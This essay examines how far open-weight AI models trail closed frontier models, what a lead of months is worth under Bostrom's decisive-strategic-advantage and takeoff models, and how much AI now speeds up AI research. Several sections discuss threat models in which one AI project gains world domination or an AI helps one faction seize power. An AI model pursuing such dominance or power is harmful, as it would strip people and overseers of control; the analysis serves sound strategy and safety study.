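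This is plausible, but nobody outside Moonshot knows what the company trained on. Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which suggests that a developer can improve these skills quickly once it concentrates on them. Someone who downloads a distilled model gets its abilities however the developer obtained them. Distillation therefore doesn't distort the public lag, though it does distort estimates of how well Chinese developers would do if they lost access to American models.

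Most of these estimates also leave out models that developers have trained but not released. SemiAnalysis calculates that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in the middle of February, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5. Adding that wait to the 93 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed in December gives almost seven months. That is an upper estimate, because Moonshot must also have spent time between training its model and selling it. It is also uncertain, because the relevant wait is for Fable 5.1, which is unknown.

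### When frontier performance fits on a gaming card

Most people can't run Kimi K3 at home because it needs many expensive chips, so the lag is longer for an individual with one good computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier AI within a year.

The September ECI scores allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, which take up 17.5 gigabytes at half a byte each and fit on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Alibaba released it on April 14, 2026, two days short of a year after the first closed model with a higher score, OpenAI's o3, came out on April 16, 2025. Google's Gemma 4 31B, also released in April 2026, was about 15 months behind.

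So the finding of a lag of about a year still held in April for the better of these two models, and Toner's guess of a couple of years looks too long for general ability. The lag for home users could be longer, because shrinking each parameter to half a byte usually reduces accuracy slightly and long tasks need extra memory.

### Is the gap closing?

The lag appears to be shrinking. SemiAnalysis took the first important closed model of each era and timed how long open-weight models needed to match it on that era's tests. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

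| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, time to match an era's first model | 8.5 months (reasoning) | 4.8 and 6 months (agents) |
| AISI, hacking | 6–10 months (open-weight models from January to September 2025) | 4–7 months (April and June 2026) |
| Raschka, lag at release | 130 days (DeepSeek R1, January 2025) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |
| Epoch AI, general ability with near-ties allowed | 3.5 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |

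SemiAnalysis concludes that the catch-up time halves with every era, but there have been only three eras, and six months is not half of 8.5. Its staff still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on the tests they chose. Raschka's figure for November rests on one release, and a month later Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. AISI's estimate is the best evidence of the three because the same testers used the same 70 tasks throughout, but it covers only hacking and stops before any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview.

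Other measures show no narrowing. Epoch AI's two estimates are too close together and too uncertain to show a change in either direction. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and grew afterwards. Similarly, in the ECI table, the lag at release was about a month for Llama 3.1 and R1, and between three and seven months for every model since.

Open-weight models have most likely been about six months behind the best closed models in general ability since mid-2025, with a shorter lag just after a strong open-weight release. They have caught up somewhat in hacking. The lag is probably longer on long, difficult tasks, and longer still if measured from when a closed developer first had the model.

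The same lag in months now means a larger gap in ability, however. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by six points a year on its Epoch Capabilities Index before reasoning models arrived, and has risen by 14 points a year since. A six-month lag therefore used to mean a gap of three points and now means a gap of seven.

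## What a lead of months or years is worth

What a leader can do with a lead of about six months depends on how fast AI is improving. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument about this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked whether one AI project could get a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world. Such a project could then set up a "singleton", his term for a world order in which a single body, such as a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI system, makes the top-level decisions.

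### Lags in past races

Bostrom compared the lag between the first and second projects with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff is shorter than the lag, the first project finishes its takeoff before the second one starts. He estimated likely lags from six races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
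|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

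The lags depend on the choice of dates. Bostrom lists a Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1953, but the 36-month lag fits only the more advanced design of November 1955. The one-month lag in spaceflight ends with Alan Shepard's 15-minute flight, which did not reach orbit. The first American orbited the Earth ten months after the first Russian. The dates for intercontinental missiles are for when each country put them into service, although the Soviet Union had flown one successfully more than a year before the United States. All six cases were also races, which tend to have short lags.

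Bostrom concluded that leads of a few months to a few years are typical for strategically important technologies. A takeoff lasting days or weeks would therefore very probably have a single winner, while a takeoff lasting decades would leave several projects close together.

In between, a short lead could still be decisive. Suppose the takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months ahead. Nine months after starting, each project's AI passes what Bostrom calls the crossover, where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three months later it is superintelligent. The leader then finishes in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover.

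One of Bostrom's growth models shows how the value of a lead can change while its length stays the same. AI capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover, and then grows according to

dI/dt = (c + I) · I

where I is the system's capability and c is the constant contribution from people. The multiplication by I means that further improvements get easier as the system improves. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18.

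In this model, a four-month lead is a 17% advantage in capability before the crossover. Twelve months after the leader crosses, the advantage is 81%, and at 17 months the leader is more than five times as capable as the follower. In the equation, capability becomes infinite at 18 months, which is physically impossible, and Bostrom says the assumptions would fail before then. The result reverses if improvements get harder to find, as Chollet expects.

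Bostrom thought a large lead might also make copying harder. He compared followers to cyclists who lose the shelter of the leader's slipstream if they drop too far back. Developers who can't afford the experiments needed to test a leader's published ideas may already have this problem.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The atomic bomb is the closest historical case to a decisive lead. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. Each bomb had an explosive force of roughly 20,000 tons of TNT, enough to destroy the center of a city, but the country had only two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. It kept them unassembled, and a team of 39 people needed more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers could carry them, and all were based in New Mexico until 1948.

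In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and thought the Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had recently won a war in which it lost around 27 million people and much of its industry.

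The monopoly gave the United States little diplomatic leverage either. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. When the Soviets blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but those planes could not carry atomic bombs. The United States broke the blockade by flying in food and coal. The monopoly may have deterred an invasion of Western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin would have ordered one.

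Some people still think the American lead could have been decisive. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that Stalin had survived worse losses in 1941 and 1942. Grace thought American domination was plausible, but that a small group inside the project could hardly have achieved it. That distinction matters for AI because much of the worry is about a single company or a few of its staff.

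The American nuclear advantage was probably greatest after the monopoly ended. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,100 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 120. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes how senior American officers argued for attacking before the Soviets could retaliate effectively. President Eisenhower said, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets," and rejected the idea because of the expected deaths.

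Pimpale therefore counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner might plausibly use it. The owner must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. Against a nuclear power, this means being able to prevent or tolerate retaliation. An attacker might try to destroy every missile and submarine at once, or build defenses good enough to stop the missiles that survive. Either would probably require new hardware, tests and training, which take time even if an AI produces the designs quickly.

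Countries took years to accumulate bombs, whereas anyone with a trained AI model can copy it in hours. Their chips limit how many copies they can run, but they may already have those chips when training ends. So a lead of a few months is worth most in work that needs no factory, such as finding software flaws. If a hostile state had been first to find the weaknesses in internet codes that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026, it could have exploited them secretly until someone else noticed.

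### Leads without a sudden takeoff

Daniel Kokotajlo argued against the view that AI will advance across many projects at once. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI would transform the economy as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had predicted. Even then, he put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

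He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. His example was Germany in 1939 attacking the world of 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years could be worth as much as those 30 years.

To explain how such a lead might arise, he imagined projects that can all use published ideas but keep some of their own secret. The project with the most secrets can then use more ideas than any other, even if the rest of the world makes more discoveries in total. It would have to limit leaks and rely on investors' money for perhaps five years.

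Christiano replied that a company that sells its technology can spend the proceeds on more research. A project that sold nothing would fall behind, especially in an economy growing so fast that investors who were rich one year would be relatively poor soon after. He thought a major state could pull ahead and win a war, but he was much more doubtful that a company could.

Grace objected that the 30-year figure came from the largest countries. A project spending $1 billion a year had about 1/100,000 of the world's output, so it would need to double almost 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés started with a tiny fraction of Mexico's resources and ruled it within a few years. But Cortés had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. Kokotajlo thinks an AI could also win by helping one human faction against another.

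The German example is weak too, because an army from 1939 would soon have run out of fuel and spare parts in 1910. Kokotajlo later wrote that his original argument contained a big mistake and recommended leaving the post out of a collection of the site's best work. A reader who reviewed the post thought its core claim still held.

AI companies have since found a way around part of Christiano's objection by selling access to closed models, which lets them earn money without giving away most of their secrets. They have also grown. Anthropic is now spending on compute at a rate of about $40 billion a year, or one part in 3,000 of world output, and that spending would have to double between 11 and 12 times to equal world output.

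In a guest section of Grace's notes, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A team with $40 billion would need a 250-fold rise to produce the same output, which is still far beyond anything a company has reported. Grace also points out that a powerful AI may not act as one unit, because thousands of customers can run copies for their own purposes.

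### The arithmetic of a faster leader

Suppose we measure capability in months of progress at the old pace, and a leader is four months ahead. The leader then doubles its pace, so after *t* months it has reached 4 + 2*t*, while a follower that hasn't sped up has reached *t*. The table shows the position after a year, depending on when the follower also doubles its pace. The points column takes the old pace to be 14 points a year, the recent trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

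| Follower doubles its pace | Capability gap, in months of old-pace progress | Gap in index points | Calendar lag | Time to catch a leader that stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 4 | 5 | 2 months | 2 months |
| After two months | 6 | 7 | 3 months | 3 months |
| After four months, on reaching the leader's starting level | 8 | 9 | 4 months | 4 months |
| Never | 16 | 19 | 8 months | 16 months |

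If a follower speeds up when it reaches the capability level at which the leader sped up, it repeats the leader's path four months later. The lag stays at four months, but the leader now makes twice as much progress in that time, so the capability gap doubles. If the follower never speeds up, the gap after a year equals 16 months of progress at the old pace and keeps growing.

Open-weight models have so far resembled the follower in the third row. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Other developers soon copied those models, so the lag in months hardly changed, though the gap in points grew.

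The last column matters for safety because a leader that wants to stop and check whether its AI is under control has only as long as the follower needs to catch up. If both have doubled their pace, the leader has a larger advantage in capability but no more time to pause than before. Aschenbrenner's hope of pausing for six months in the middle of a race would require a longer lag or a much slower follower.

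### How much AI speeds up AI research

Developers now have direct evidence that AI speeds up their research, though they disagree about how much. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also publish how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide up their compute.

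Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports results from a test in which Claude tries to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 managed about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

In another test, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

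Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked Claude for the next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Since Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than researchers overall.

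Staff estimates of their own productivity are higher than most outside estimates. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster. Guesses in the discussion of that post were closer to one and a half times. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that the eightfold rise in code per engineer implies more than a twofold gain for individual researchers. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

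METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence. METR spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. It estimates that Anthropic's current pace on well-specified tasks is about twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

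METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This fits Anthropic's statement in August. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

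Benchmark scores are good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but weaker evidence that it is pulling away from its rivals. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its scores have been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. The difference may be because rivals have sped up less, but Bot Mutiny reports two other explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

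### Whether followers get the same tools

A follower can rent the leader's model to speed up its own research, but it has to wait for the release. If the wait is the 114 days that SemiAnalysis estimated for Mythos, a follower four months behind would get a comparable model only about a week sooner by renting than by building its own. Renting helps much more if the follower is ten months behind. Chinese-owned companies can't rent Anthropic's models under its terms.

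Anthropic treats knowledge of how to use AI in research as a competitive advantage. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. OpenAI, its closest American rival, seems to have similar tools anyway, since its unreleased models found weaknesses in internet codes within months of Anthropic's models doing so.

Chinese developers can use their own models, including Kimi K3, but they have fewer chips for running agents and experiments. If AI-driven research mostly needs good models, they will probably speed up a few months after the leaders, and their lag will stay about the same. If it needs enormous amounts of compute, they will speed up less and their lag will grow.

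Anthropic considers it unlikely that progress will stall soon, but a stall would help followers. The leader would slow first, and followers could close the gap by repeating work already shown to be possible. A shortage of chips or electricity could slow everyone without closing the gap, because the leader would still have more of both.

The leading companies have begun to discuss slowing down together. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on training loss, the error a model makes in predicting text. Developers would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

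Such an agreement would let the leaders pause without losing ground to one another, but developers outside it would keep catching up. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but warns that a limit based on loss has drawbacks. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could stay under the limit and still make its models much better at AI research.
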